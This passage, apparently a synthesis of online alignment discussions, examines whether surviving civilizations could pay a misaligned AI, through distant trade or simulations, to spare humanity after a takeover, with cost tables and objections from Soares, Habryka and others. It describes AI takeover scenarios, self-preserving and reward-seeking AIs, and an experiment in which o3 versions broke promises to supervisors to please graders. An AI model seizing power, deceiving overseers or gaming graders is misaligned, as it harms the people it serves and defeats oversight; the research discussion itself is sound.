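Another 2025 proposal was that civilizations should choose their strategies at random, because if one survivor can rescue many others, it is dangerous for everyone to make the same mistake. The proposer suggested generating a random number on an agreed date. If it fell in the top 5%, people would follow the advice of Soares and Yudkowsky with less argument and more urgency, even if that meant quitting their jobs at AI labs.

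In the three-planet example, randomizing could raise everyone's chance of being spared. Suppose exactly one of two strategies works, and everybody thinks the first has a 60% chance of being the right one. If all three planets choose it, they have a 60% chance of surviving together. If each tosses a coin instead, the chance that all three choose wrongly is 12.5%, so the people on each planet again have an 87.5% chance of being spared. But each planet's chance of keeping control of its own future falls from 60% to 50%. The proposer acknowledged that this would be a bad trade for a total utilitarian who cares only about the number of happy lives.

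## Paying an AI in something it wants

A trading partner that exists, wins and keeps its word must still offer something the AI values. Writers usually assume the AI is a paperclip maximizer because that is the easiest kind to compensate. A partner in another branch can make paperclips as well as the AI can. Nobody knows what a real misaligned AI would want. It might want something that no distant partner can provide, or partners might be unable to find out what it wants.

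### Goals that a distant payer can serve

The trade variant works best for an AI that wants as many of some object as possible, wherever they are. An AI that values only the paperclips it makes itself gains nothing from paperclips in another branch. The simulation variant can still offer this AI something it wants, because whoever runs the simulation can release the AI from it and give it ten planets to control.

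The same is true of an AI that cares only about its own survival. A distant copy that lives forever doesn't help such an AI unless it counts the copy as itself, but if it is in a simulation, the simulators decide whether it keeps running. Matolcsi argued in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that humans could ask much more of such an AI, because one extra planet hardly makes it safer. He proposed the same terms for an AI that wants only to finish a huge but limited task, or to protect its reward signal, the score its training taught it to pursue.

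The table lists his terms. Its last two columns assume that the AI assigns a 10% chance to being in a simulation, and that handing over power in a real world carries a 1% risk of destruction.

| What the AI does after taking over | Survival if simulated | Survival if real | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a successor aligned with humans and hands over power | 100% | 99% | 99.1% |
| Keeps power and leaves humans free on Earth | 50% | 100% | 95% |
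| Harms humans | At most 25% | 100% | At most 92.5% |

The successor could include a safeguard that protects the old AI and leaves it room for its task. If *s* is the chance of being in a simulation and *d* is the risk that handing over power adds if the world is real, the AI should hand over power when *s*/2 exceeds (1 − *s*)*d*. At a 10% chance of simulation, it should accept an added risk of up to 5.6 percentage points. At 1%, the limit is about half a point.

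Matolcsi would give even a hostile AI some chance of survival, partly so that the proposal would remain an offer and not a threat. He added a rule for AIs that choose not to scheme and let their makers train them into alignment. The simulators would save a copy of such an AI from before training changed its values, revive it outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power and gave it back. Without that rule, an AI would have to take over to earn anything.

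A survival-seeking AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and grant every copy eternal life. Suppose humans win in 1% of branches and run a million simulations in each. An AI that wins in the other 99% needs only about 10,000 simulations per branch to match the humans' total. Matolcsi didn't know how such an AI would weigh this option, but he thought it would at least spare humans, since that takes few resources and still helps the AI if humans are running the simulation. He later said that the more ambitious deal works only on an AI that isn't updateless, and agreed that it would probably fail.

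A distant trading partner would find it hard to reward an AI whose goal is a limited task. If the AI wants a certain calculation finished at least once, anywhere, then in a large enough universe someone has probably finished it already, and the partner can add nothing. If the AI wants to finish the calculation itself, only the simulation variant gives it a reason to cooperate.

An AI that discounts the future values a reward less the longer it has to wait. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a planet delivered in 1,000 years is worth about 1/23,000 of a planet today, so simulators would have to offer more than 23,000 planets, instead of ten, to outweigh one planet now. If delivery takes 10,000 years, the whole reachable universe isn't enough. Earth is also a large part of what an impatient AI values, because it can use Earth immediately but has to wait for the galaxies. Simulators can avoid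 much of this problem by delivering the reward as soon as the AI has bound itself to leave humans alone, so that little time passes for the AI before it receives the reward.

Some goals concern the particular humans who made the AI. An AI that wants to control these people, or to keep them in some state, wouldn't value ten planets of anything. Simulators could not let it do this to conscious simulated humans, and the AI might lose interest if it found out that the humans were unconscious imitations or actors. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators promise to negotiate. If the simulated AI first binds itself to leave its humans alone, the simulators reveal themselves and look for a deal that they find morally acceptable and that the AI likes as much as getting its wish on ten planets.

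He would treat abhorrent goals in the same way. An AI that wants to fill space with rats on heroin is no harder to bargain with than a paperclip maximizer, since he doesn't much mind the rats. But if an AI most enjoys hunting foxes, he would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing and that the AI finds less authentic. If it values a robot hunt at least a third as much as a real one, it does at least as well as it would have with real foxes. Even a total utilitarian might like a larger trade of this kind, in which the AI gives up the worst of its plans across the universe and receives a good deal outside the simulation.

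Matolcsi accepted that some AIs would want things that allow no compromise, and that such an AI might destroy Earth even if it believed in the simulators. Another participant noted that restricting how an AI may use its payment could greatly reduce the payment's value to it.

Matolcsi also described an AI that is miserable as long as the universe isn't all paperclips, yet doesn't want anyone to shut it down. Decent simulators would refuse to create such a being, so it could infer that its world is real and that it can safely kill everyone. He thought this AI was unlikely and would not give up his rule against creating miserable lives in order to deal with it.

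### Would trained systems respond?

Today's developers don't train paperclip maximizers. They reward a model when a grader, usually an automated process, approves of its answer. One possible result is a reward-seeker, a model that works out what the grader will approve of and does that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research put the question for the bargain in the title of an essay of February 2026, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

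His organisation's other writing on such systems gives reasons for both answers. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), many AIs that pursue reward or something like it would be satisfied at modest or trivial cost, which would make them easier to pay. But separate instances of such an AI generally have no goal in common, because each cares only about the reward for what it is doing now. A payer who wanted to influence one instance would have to reward that instance, because it wouldn't care about planets given to its successors.

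Distant rewards could also work against humans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises the speculative possibility that AIs that care about reward over a longer period would help with a takeover, expecting the winning AIs to reward them afterwards.

Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more responsive to food, but only while it thinks obeying the trainer is the best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see it, or somebody has spilled a bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is less useful than a full one. An AI that has taken over the world is much like the dog near the spilled food, since it can probably set its own reward. A distant trading partner would have to offer something the AI couldn't give itself, such as safety from whoever might be simulating it.

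In experiments, some models have acted on their beliefs about who is rewarding them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while in the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

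| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In separate tests of coding style, the models tended to become more sensitive to graders during training, while their sensitivity to differences between other authorities changed comparatively little. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and versions that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

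This result is relevant to Matolcsi's plan to leave evidence for a future AI to read. The models learned their beliefs from documents, even though many of those beliefs were deliberately false and rather implausible, such as that a company's leaders insisted on one style of loop in computer code. But the researchers fed each model a whole collection of documents written to instill those beliefs. A few blog posts among everything else an AI reads would probably have much less effect.

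The graders in the experiment were also ordinary and close at hand. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, describes the second kind as reasoning that it will please its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect whether it achieves its other aim. To influence it after a takeover, a trading partner would have to know that aim and offer something that advances it.

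### Paperclips, gold obelisks and everything else

Payers who simulate an AI can examine it and ask what it would like. In the trade variant, they never meet the AI they are paying, which Soares considered a serious obstacle. If humans survive in 1% of branches, he wrote in 2022, the other 99% are split among AIs with many different goals. Paperclip maximizers might hold 1%, AIs that build giant gold obelisks another 1%, and so on. Survivors would find it hard to work out exactly what killed their counterparts, and they would have many more AIs to pay. He allowed that survivors might spend some stars on a mixture of likely goals and so buy humans an asteroid in many places, but he thought this was doubtful.

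Matolcsi answered that the number of possible goals doesn't matter if surviving civilizations choose at random which one to serve. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, all equally common, and humans and AIs win in branches of equal measure. Each surviving civilization draws one goal and fills ten planets with whatever serves it, provided that an AI with that goal would spare its makers. An AI that wants to build obelisks, for example, controls 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the branches where AIs win, and gives up one planet in each. Human civilizations draw that goal in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the branches where they survive, and fill ten planets with obelisks in each. The AI therefore gets ten planets for every one it gives up, the same return as if it were the only kind of misaligned AI.

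A civilization can pick one goal at random and give it all ten planets, rather than make 2¹⁰⁰ separate trades. Dividing the planets among all the goals would give each one about 47 milligrams of matter, about a twentieth of a paperclip, so picking one goal works better for anything that comes in whole units.

Payers have to draw each goal as often as it really occurs. Suppose AIs with a certain goal hold a share *q* of the doomed branches, and a share *r* of payers draw that goal. Sparing humans is worthwhile for those AIs only if the offer is more than *q*/*r* planets. If payers draw obelisks ten times too rarely, AIs that want obelisks only break even on an offer of ten planets. If payers draw them a thousand times too rarely, the offer has to exceed a thousand planets, which a civilization with billions of galaxies could still offer. Matolcsi thought survivors could get the frequencies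 about right by simulating how such AIs come to exist. He was a little worried that he had the argument wrong, and said he would fall back on simulations if so.

If a single surviving civilization draws only one goal to promote, almost every AI gets nothing. The trade is then worthwhile only for an AI that is updateless enough to judge its policy by the odds before the draw.

### Gas in the corner of a box

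Soares next objected that survivors can only draw from AIs that seem plausible to them, and there may be vastly more of those than AIs that really exist.

He compared the problem to a box of gas. Somebody once squeezed all the gas into one corner and then let it spread out. A physicist who measures the temperature and pressure today can easily write down an arrangement of molecules that fits the measurements. But if the physicist ran that arrangement backwards, the molecules would almost certainly not return to the corner. If the corner was an eighth of the box and the box held only 100 molecules, far fewer than a real one holds, the chance that a plausible arrangement leads back to the corner would be (1/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁹⁰.

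In his view, the histories that quantum physics gives any real weight are like thin, wiggly curves drawn all over a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk but hard to pick one on a curve. Similarly, survivors who tried to pay the AI that killed some other humans would nearly always pay an AI that never existed.

Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the survivors' guesses have 50 more bits of entropy than reality does, only one payment in 2⁵⁰ goes to a real AI. Soares's best guess was that a distant branch of humanity would still have at least 50 extra bits after devoting whole stars to the problem. If only one such branch in a billion survives, that adds another 30 bits, and with 80 extra bits the survivors' entire wealth wouldn't buy one star. He thought they could easily be left with 1,000 extra bits,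 which would make their offers worthless.

How well survivors can offer an AI something it wants depends on how closely the AI's goal is tied to its history. They need to know only how often AIs want each thing, not which civilization died. If many different histories produce AIs that want paperclips, survivors could estimate the share of paperclip maximizers without knowing any particular history. But if each AI wants some peculiar pattern of molecules that depends on accidents of its training, nearly every pattern the survivors pick will be one that no real AI wants.

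### Two AIs, one of them in a simulation

Matolcsi couldn't see how the objection would apply to simulations, since they only require that the AI be unable to tell whether its world is real. He saw no reason why a young AI would know more about which worlds are real than a civilization spanning galaxies, and he used a puzzle to make this point.

Suppose there is no multiverse and only two AIs exist. One wants paperclips and lives in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy. The other wants corkscrews and lives in the real world. Their worlds differ in many ways, but neither AI can tell whether its own is the simulation. God tells both of them that they are the only two AIs, that one of them is in a simulation, and what each would get for giving up a planet. The simulated AI would get ten real planets in return, while the real AI would get nothing.

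Matolcsi expected both AIs to give up a planet, because each sees a 50% chance of gaining ten planets and a 50% chance of losing one, for an average gain of 4.5. The corkscrew maximizer would therefore spare its humans, even though the aliens have never heard of corkscrews and nobody ever rewards it. On this view, the simulated AI can be very different from the real one.

Soares thought God's announcement was misleading because it makes the two AIs seem equally likely to exist. A real AI gets no such announcement. It sees a world that seems to follow from the big bang and gives some probability *p* to being in that world. The simulators could have chosen any of about 2ᴺ plausible worlds, where *N* is the entropy of their guesses in bits, so the probability that they chose to simulate exactly this one is about *p* × 2⁻ᴺ. If *N* is 100, they would need more than 10²⁹ simulations, at ten planets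 each, to make sparing humans worthwhile. That would take far more planets than the reachable universe contains.

Matolcsi replied that the same factor applies whether the AI's world is real or simulated. The AI can't tell which details real physics would be likely to produce, so the details it sees are just as surprising if its world is real. Suppose evolved life succeeds at alignment in half of all branches, and each success runs two simulations of an AI takeover. An AI that knows only this should put the chance that it is in a simulation at two thirds. If it then learns that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and who runs the company that built it, the chance stays at two thirds, because each fact is equally surprising in a real world and a simulated one.

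A commenter tested this reply on an ideal Solomonoff reasoner, which considers every program that could have produced what it sees and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program for a real Earth has to compute the branching universe and pick out a branch. A program for a simulated Earth has to do that and then find one simulation inside the branch, so it is longer and gets less weight. Matolcsi objected that the two are about equally long, because one has to specify where Earth is and the other where the server is. If necessary, he said, payers could let life evolve naturally on a distant planet and watch it from space.

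Soares answered that the lengths would match if the simulators had only one possible simulation to run, but they have 2ᴺ to choose from. Starting from natural evolution wouldn't help much either. That is like guessing where the gas molecules were ten minutes ago and letting them move from there. The guess would have to go back almost to the big bang.

Soares also argued that the AI can reasonably be confident that its world has an orderly past, even though no AI could check this by recomputing the history of the universe, because an orderly past is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees. AIs that don't exist would wrongly draw the same conclusion, but since they don't exist, nobody is misled. He admitted that this felt like an inelegant trick, and that nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such questions.

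### What Soares conceded

Soares changed his mind in private while he and Matolcsi were drafting the terms of a bet on the question. He then gave two reasons.

One was that payers could sample from reality after all, by watching their own region of space for living aliens about to launch a misaligned AI and using that AI as the sample. The sample would then come from the same physical processes that produce the AIs on doomed worlds, so the payers' guesses would add almost no entropy. This requires such aliens to exist nearby and the payers to stay hidden from them, but Soares accepted that some worlds would meet both conditions.

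The other reason applies even if the payers' guesses are very poor. An AI should accept the offer as long as the simulations are convincing and it can't predict how the goals of real and simulated AIs differ. Misaligned AIs as a group get more resources by accepting, so each can expect more for itself. The corkscrew maximizer's choice in the puzzle is therefore correct, even though all the payments go to AIs that exist only in simulations.

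Soares withdrew the argument that simulators must be able to target real AIs. He still thought the scheme amounts to selling humans to nearby aliens, because aliens who find a misaligned AI in their own region could openly buy its makers from it. Matolcsi also wanted to run simulations of invented situations, preferably with actors or unconscious imitations in place of the humans. These simulations would give an AI a reason to behave even if it later learned that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

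Another commenter thought Soares should not have conceded. The commenter argued that if the simulators' guesses are as spread out as Soares had claimed, nearly all the worlds they might simulate don't match anything physics produces. An ideal reasoner would therefore expect a simulated world to differ noticeably from a real one. If it found itself in a world that fits real physics exactly, it would rule out almost every simulation and conclude that its world was real. The commenter acknowledged that no limited mind can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, as the argument requires, and wasn't sure that the argument applied to such minds.

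A participant replied that the entropy argument does show how hard it would be, even for another superintelligence, to fool a superintelligence about where it is. Those offering the trade could interfere with its attempts to check, but that would strain any trade and come close to a threat. If they couldn't fool it, they could obtain dramatically less through trade, except where they tested real aliens in their own region. The participant considered the point moot because that option remains.

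Matolcsi's scheme makes the AI commit early, before it could tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. In the trade variant, a mature AI that is sure its world is real can take as long as it likes to estimate how often payers draw its goal. If they can draw only from their own guesses, and its goal is peculiar, it may well conclude that they almost never draw it.

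## What the bargain costs and who could afford it

An AI that trusts its trading partners and wants what they can provide still has to compare their offer with what it would give up by sparing humans. In the toy case, it would give up one planet, so an offer of ten was plenty. But leaving people alive on Earth may also slow the AI's expansion or weaken its control while it is taking over, and either could make it lose far more than a planet.

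### When the AI should accept

Suppose payers have measure *P* and give a fraction *f* of their resources to AIs that spare their makers. Doomed branches have measure *D*, and sparing humans costs the AI in each of them a fraction *c* of everything it could have had. If winners everywhere control about the same amount, an AI with linear returns that cares about every branch should accept when

*P* × *f* > *D* × *c*.

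The left side is what misaligned AIs receive and the right side is what they give up, both weighted by measure. An AI that thinks there is only a 10% chance that its trading partners exist and will keep their word should divide the left side by ten.

Soares accepted a version of this condition with *D* rounded up to 1. He wrote that if humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worth something so long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than the AI loses by preserving humans. The rounding makes little difference when humanity rarely survives, but if humans win half the time, the exact version requires them to offer only half as much.

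### The price of land and the price of time

The Earth and the Sun's light are a trivial part of what the AI would give up in the bargain. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. Earth is therefore less than one part in 10²⁶ of the matter in those stars. Even if the AI left humans the Sun's entire output, it would lose only about one part in 10²⁰ of the available starlight. One commenter added that the AI loses none of the Sun's light until it could otherwise have captured it.

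The AI would lose much more from the delay. The fastest way to send probes into space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable, so an AI that spared humans would have to start more slowly. Matolcsi estimated this loss using Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, or roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters.

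That proportion is nearly the same for ships travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, so it hardly depends on how good the AI's engineering is. It does depend on the standard model of cosmology being right, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars, so an offer of ten planets would fall far short of compensating an AI for a year's delay. Matolcsi recognised this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and said that people making an offer should find out how much the AI expects to lose and promise significantly more. He thought that people who didn't want their families to die could easily raise up to one part in ten million of humanity's resources, which is about 2,000 galaxies.

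An AI loses more by delaying its expansion if aliens are also expanding, because they will take some of what it doesn't reach in time. Matolcsi reasoned that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. He concluded that a year's delay reduces what the AI gets by at most one part in a hundred million.

This limit is a little too low for the worst case he describes. Suppose there are aliens 100 million light years away in every direction, and they and the AI set out at the same time at nearly the speed of light. The AI then gets a sphere with a radius of 50 million light years. If it starts a year late, the frontier is half a light year closer, and the sphere loses about three parts in a hundred million of its volume.

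The delay could also be much shorter than a year. Matolcsi thought a sensible AI would want to solve its own alignment problem before launching probes it might lose control of. If that took a while, it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime and lose little by leaving Earth alone. Ord similarly argues that a year's wait is worthwhile for any spacefaring civilization if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. Another commenter suggested that the AI could move everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tons, or about 125 tons per person, dismantle Earth, and provide a new planet a few thousand years later.

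Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought the AI would lose much more. He expected an AI that couldn't turn its home planet into an ideal base to lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. Matolcsi said he would be surprised if keeping humans alive delayed the AI by more than a year. On cosmic expansion alone, Ord's figures support Matolcsi's view. A delay would have to last about 50 million years to lose even 1% of the reachable universe, so a loss of that size would have to come from something other than lost time.

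### Restraint during the takeover

Habryka's main concern was that humans might threaten the AI's victory. He granted that an AI with a guaranteed victory might lose little by sparing them, though he thought even that was too much for the bargain to be worthwhile. But in each extra year on Earth, somebody could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike.

An AI that loses power loses nearly everything, so if sparing humans lowers its chance of keeping control by one in a thousand, *c* is about one in a thousand. That is as much as it would lose to cosmic expansion in 5 million years.

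Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of this added risk. One commenter thought that an AI's trading partners could change what it did once it had nearly complete control by offering between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources. Changing its takeover plans would take much more, and if several AIs were racing one another, even a short delay could take an extremely large amount.

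Matolcsi largely agreed. He would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed, but he admitted that a few planets are negligible compared with a better chance of being the first AI to take over. If using weapons of mass destruction against a powerful country improved that chance, his offer wouldn't deter the AI. He thought the offer could still protect people whose deaths gained the AI nothing. For example, he doubted that hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in any takeover.

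### A small change in the guesses

Greenblatt's conservative guess is that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and gives a millionth of that share to rescues, which is a hundred-millionth of the total. If misaligned AIs control the other 99%, and each loses a hundred-millionth of its share by waiting a year, together they lose 0.99 hundred-millionths of the total. They would receive only about 1% more than they lose.

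If delay causes losses only through cosmic expansion, the same compensation is 50 times what they lose. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time, with a one-year delay unless otherwise noted.

| What changes | Delay costs 1 part in 5 billion a year | Delay costs 1 part in 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts: paid 50 times its cost | Barely accepts: paid 1.01 times its cost |
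| Evolved life holds 10% | Accepts: 560 times | Accepts: 11 times |
| Evolved life holds 0.1% | Accepts: 5 times | Refuses: a tenth |
| Evolved life holds 0.01% | Refuses: half | Refuses: a hundredth |
| Payers give a hundred-thousandth | Accepts: 500 times | Accepts: 10 times |
| Payers give a ten-millionth | Accepts: 5 times | Refuses: a tenth |
| Payers give a hundred-millionth | Refuses: half | Refuses: a hundredth |
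| The delay is five weeks | Accepts: 500 times | Accepts: 10 times |
| The delay is ten years | Accepts: 5 times | Refuses: a tenth |
| The delay is a hundred years | Refuses: half | Refuses: a hundredth |
| Sparing humans adds a one in a million risk of losing power | Refuses: a hundredth | Refuses: a hundredth |

With the worst-case figure of three parts in a hundred million, Greenblatt's payment covers only a third of the AI's loss. However, elsewhere in the same discussion he guessed that evolved life controls 50% of resources. A payment of a millionth would then be 100 times the AI's loss under the higher estimate for delay. Even that payment would offset at most a one-in-a-million added risk of losing power.

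Of these inputs, only the rate of cosmic expansion has been measured. If the AIs required more compensation, evolved life could offer more, but only up to what it has. If evolved life controls 1% of everything and gives all of it away, it can compensate the AIs for an added risk of about 1%.

### Eighty people

Matolcsi imagined that everyone alive today receives an equal share of the universe if things go well. There are about 8 billion people, so 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of the universe. By giving up their shares, those 80 could cover a year's delay at the higher figure without anyone else having to agree or contribute.

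The figure assumes that humans win as often as they lose. Matolcsi added that the AIs should receive more than they give up. The next table shows how many whole shares it takes to break even at different odds.

| Share of branches in which humans win | Shares needed at 1 part in 5 billion | Shares needed at 1 part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 80 |
| 10% | 15 | 720 |
| 1% | 160 | 7,900 |
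| 0.1% | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| One in a million | 1.6 million | 80 million |
| One in 100 million | 160 million | All 8 billion |

Donors would need to give only part of what they owned. If humans won in 1% of branches, 8 million people, or about one person in a thousand, could cover a year's delay at the higher figure by each giving a thousandth of their shares.

The scheme requires a future in which individuals own resources and can spend them as they like. Soares suggested that humanity's values might converge. Matolcsi answered that a future didn't sound very glorious to him if it lacked even a tiny faction willing to spend resources on the trade, or if it stopped such a faction from acting on its values.

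### Whether payers would want to pay

Soares doubted in 2022 that survivors would think the trade worthwhile. If they exchanged half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of human flourishing, they would gain nothing, because they could have used the half they gave away for flourishing. He also guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in the same room than alone in separate rooms. On that view, spreading humanity's resources over more branches makes things worse even if the exchange loses no resources.

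Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this sounded "astronomically wrong". She thought a tiny fraction of a universe would give her nearly everything she wanted. She argued that two people in one room may be better than two people in separate rooms, but two rooms of a trillion people each are virtually as good as one room of two trillion. She would rather have a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including herself and her loved ones, than a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good.

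Another commenter objected that Kosoy had confused enjoying someone's company with thinking it good that they exist. Suppose the universe consists of two planets with no travel between them, and someone on the other planet is being tortured. Most people would want the torture to stop, even if they could never affect it or find out about it. Kosoy answered that a person can care about everyone impartially and still value each additional person less. She added that her own preferences are partial, and things matter to her only if they have some causal connection to her life.

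Someone with such preferences may still have a reason to help people in a branch that she can never affect, because Kosoy made an exception for cooperation. She would make a disproportionate sacrifice to save distant people so that they would save her and her loved ones if their positions were reversed, and the bargain requires the same willingness.

A little algebra shows how strongly returns have to diminish. Let *v* be the value that payers put on one saved Earth, as a share of the value of a whole universe that goes well. Let *k* be the value of their last resources compared with the average, so that *k* is 1 for linear returns, less than 1 for diminishing returns, and more than 1 on Soares's view. Payers gain *D* × *v* and lose about *k* × *P* × *f*. The AI accepts only if *P* × *f* is more than *D* × *c*. Some offer can therefore suit both sides only if

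*v* > *k* × *c*.

The measures have cancelled out. They determine whether payers can afford the bargain, but not whether it is a good deal for them.

Suppose the universe has 10²² star systems, the AI leaves one of them to humans, and the cost is one part in 5 billion. For a total utilitarian with linear returns, *v* is 10⁻²², about two trillion times too small. With the logarithmic curve from the toy case, the saved system is worth about 1.4% of a whole universe, and the condition holds by a factor of more than 3 billion. But if value grows with the square root of resources, *v* is 10⁻¹¹ and *k* × *c* is 10⁻¹⁰, so the payers should refuse. Almost any curve with diminishing returns met the condition in the toy case, but once the cost includes a year's delay, returns must diminish faster than they do with a square root.

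People who would give up resources out of loyalty to existing people don't need any particular curve. Matolcsi gave common-sense morality a weight far above one hundred-millionth, which satisfies the condition even with the larger sacrifice that delay requires.

### New lives in place of old ones

Habryka wasn't sure he would want to use his resources this way. If he had an aligned superintelligence, he could recreate Earth as a reserve in his own universe, or simulate it, and both seemed much easier than trading with an AI in another universe to spare the original. Anyone who wanted more of history to contain a surviving Earth could create one directly.

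If humans and AIs win equally often, whoever compensates the AI for a year's delay must give up at least one part in 5 billion of their universe. By Ord's estimate, that is between 200 billion and 20 trillion stars. Instead of giving up those stars to save one Earth, they could settle people around all of them.

Greenblatt conceded that it was "kind of crazy" to care so much about not dying in base reality when the same galaxies could support more happy simulated lives. But many people do care. According to another comment in the discussion, there is nothing strange about rescuing aliens who would have rescued us, but ordinary morality doesn't favour creating simulated people as a substitute.

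The choice is like one between paying to rescue a stranger and paying for additional births. Most people don't regard these as interchangeable, even if the births are cheaper, though total utilitarians may.

### What trade can multiply

Habryka described the bargain as a possible multiplier on success. Humans who control some universes can exchange part of what they have for something in universes they lost, but if humans don't win anywhere, they have nothing to exchange. He therefore thought that the argument shouldn't change what people do now, and that they should still try to maximize their control over the future, which would also give them more to bargain with.

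He also rejected the idea that game theory gives an AI a reason to hand over a larger part of the multiverse than humans have earned. Humans can trade for the parts they want, and may lose something in the exchange, but trading can't increase their total holdings.

Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by imagining Alice and Bob fighting over a chocolate pie. If Bob would win with probability *p*, they might agree not to fight and give him a share roughly proportional to *p*, so a 1% chance of winning would get him something like 1% of the pie. Bob can't improve his position by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins, because Alice can make simulations too and is more likely to have the resources to do so.

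If humans win in a share *p* of branches, they control about *p* of the total resources across all branches. If sparing Earth takes a share *c* of a branch's resources, then saving it in all the other branches means giving up about *c*/*p* of what humans own in each branch where they win. The commenter worried that a share of order *p* might preserve humanity for only a year, not a billion years.

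Greenblatt agreed with the reasoning but thought a very small share could be enough. He guessed that a hundred-millionth of expected resources would keep humans from being killed. Matolcsi said he was only trying to spend part of his share of order *p* on saving others, not to get more than that share.

"Multiplier" fits best for someone who, like Habryka, values resources in proportion to their amount. For someone who mainly wants people to survive, the bargain works more like a threshold. Suppose an AI must give up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare humans. If humans win in 1% of branches, they can save the humans in all the other branches by giving up about a millionth of what they own. If they win in 2%, about half as much is enough. They become unable to save everyone only when they win in fewer than about one in a hundred million branches.

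These figures also weaken the worry that a bargain would secure only a single year for humanity. Nearly all of the AI's losses from sparing humanity come at the beginning, from holding back during the takeover and starting its expansion late. One participant thought that humans could probably bargain for the whole solar system for the same reason. Once the AI's probes have left and its hold on power is secure, Earth and all the Sun's light are worth only about one part in 10²⁰ of what it can reach, so it loses billions of times as much by sparing humanity for the first year as for the billion years after it.

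## Competing bids for Earth

An offer that more than makes up for what an AI would lose by sparing humans can still fail, because another party may offer more. An AI that trades with one distant party can trade with many, and it will trade Earth, or whatever else it has to spare, to whoever gives it the most of what it wants.

Soares raised this problem in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He imagined an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in our branch turned its last planet into staples. If that AI's branch had more measure than the branches where humans survived, its offer might beat theirs. Because survivors would be scarce and would face such competition, he suspected that humans would have to give up nearly everything they owned.

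### An auction for one planet

Suppose the staple-making AI has linear returns and cares about every branch, and its branch has *m* times the measure of ours. If it turns *b* planets in its own branch into paperclips in exchange for Earth becoming staples, it loses the equivalent of *m* × *b* planets in our branch and gains one, so it will trade only if *m* × *b* is less than 1. The paperclip maximizer also values those *b* planets at *m* × *b*, but it could get a full planet of paperclips by using Earth itself. The two therefore can't make a deal, whatever the value of *m*.

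The AI in Soares's example therefore can't have linear returns. It might want some staples in as many branches as possible, and so value one planet of staples in our branch more than two in its own. But any planet would do, and an AI in our branch with billions of galaxies has plenty besides Earth to trade.

People who are attached to Earth might give ten planets for it, or a thousand, and Matolcsi said he would give a galaxy. He thought few AIs elsewhere would bid this much, because they have nothing in our universe that they already want to protect, so he expected humanity to be hard to outbid. AIs might trade with one another in other ways, for example by making objects that serve as both paperclips and corkscrews, but those trades wouldn't affect Earth.

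The table shows a simple auction in which the winner gives just over the most the runner-up would give. Bids are in planets, weighted by measure, so humans whose branches have a thousandth of the doomed branch's measure must give up 10,000 planets to bid ten. The example ignores any delay to the AI's expansion.

| Strongest rival | Rival's limit | Humans who would give up to 10 | Humans who would give up to 1,000 |
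|---|---|---|---|
| AI with linear returns | 1 | Win for just over 1 | Win for just over 1 |
| Bidder with some attachment to Earth | 50 | Lose | Win for just over 50 |
| Bidder with a strong attachment to Earth or its people | 5,000 | Lose | Lose |

A bidder who is attached to Earth wins the auction when all the others see Earth as one planet among many. If another bidder also wants this planet or these people, the result depends on who cares more and who has more to spend.

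The AI that controls Earth may also value it highly. One commenter worried that "everybody wants to eat Earth" and compared it to a Thneed, the garment in a Dr. Seuss story that everyone needs. Whoever gives up a Thneed loses as much as the receiver gains, so trading one produces no net gain. Matolcsi answered that he wants to keep Earth far more than most AIs want to use it, but admitted that an AI with plans for Earth in particular would be a hard case.

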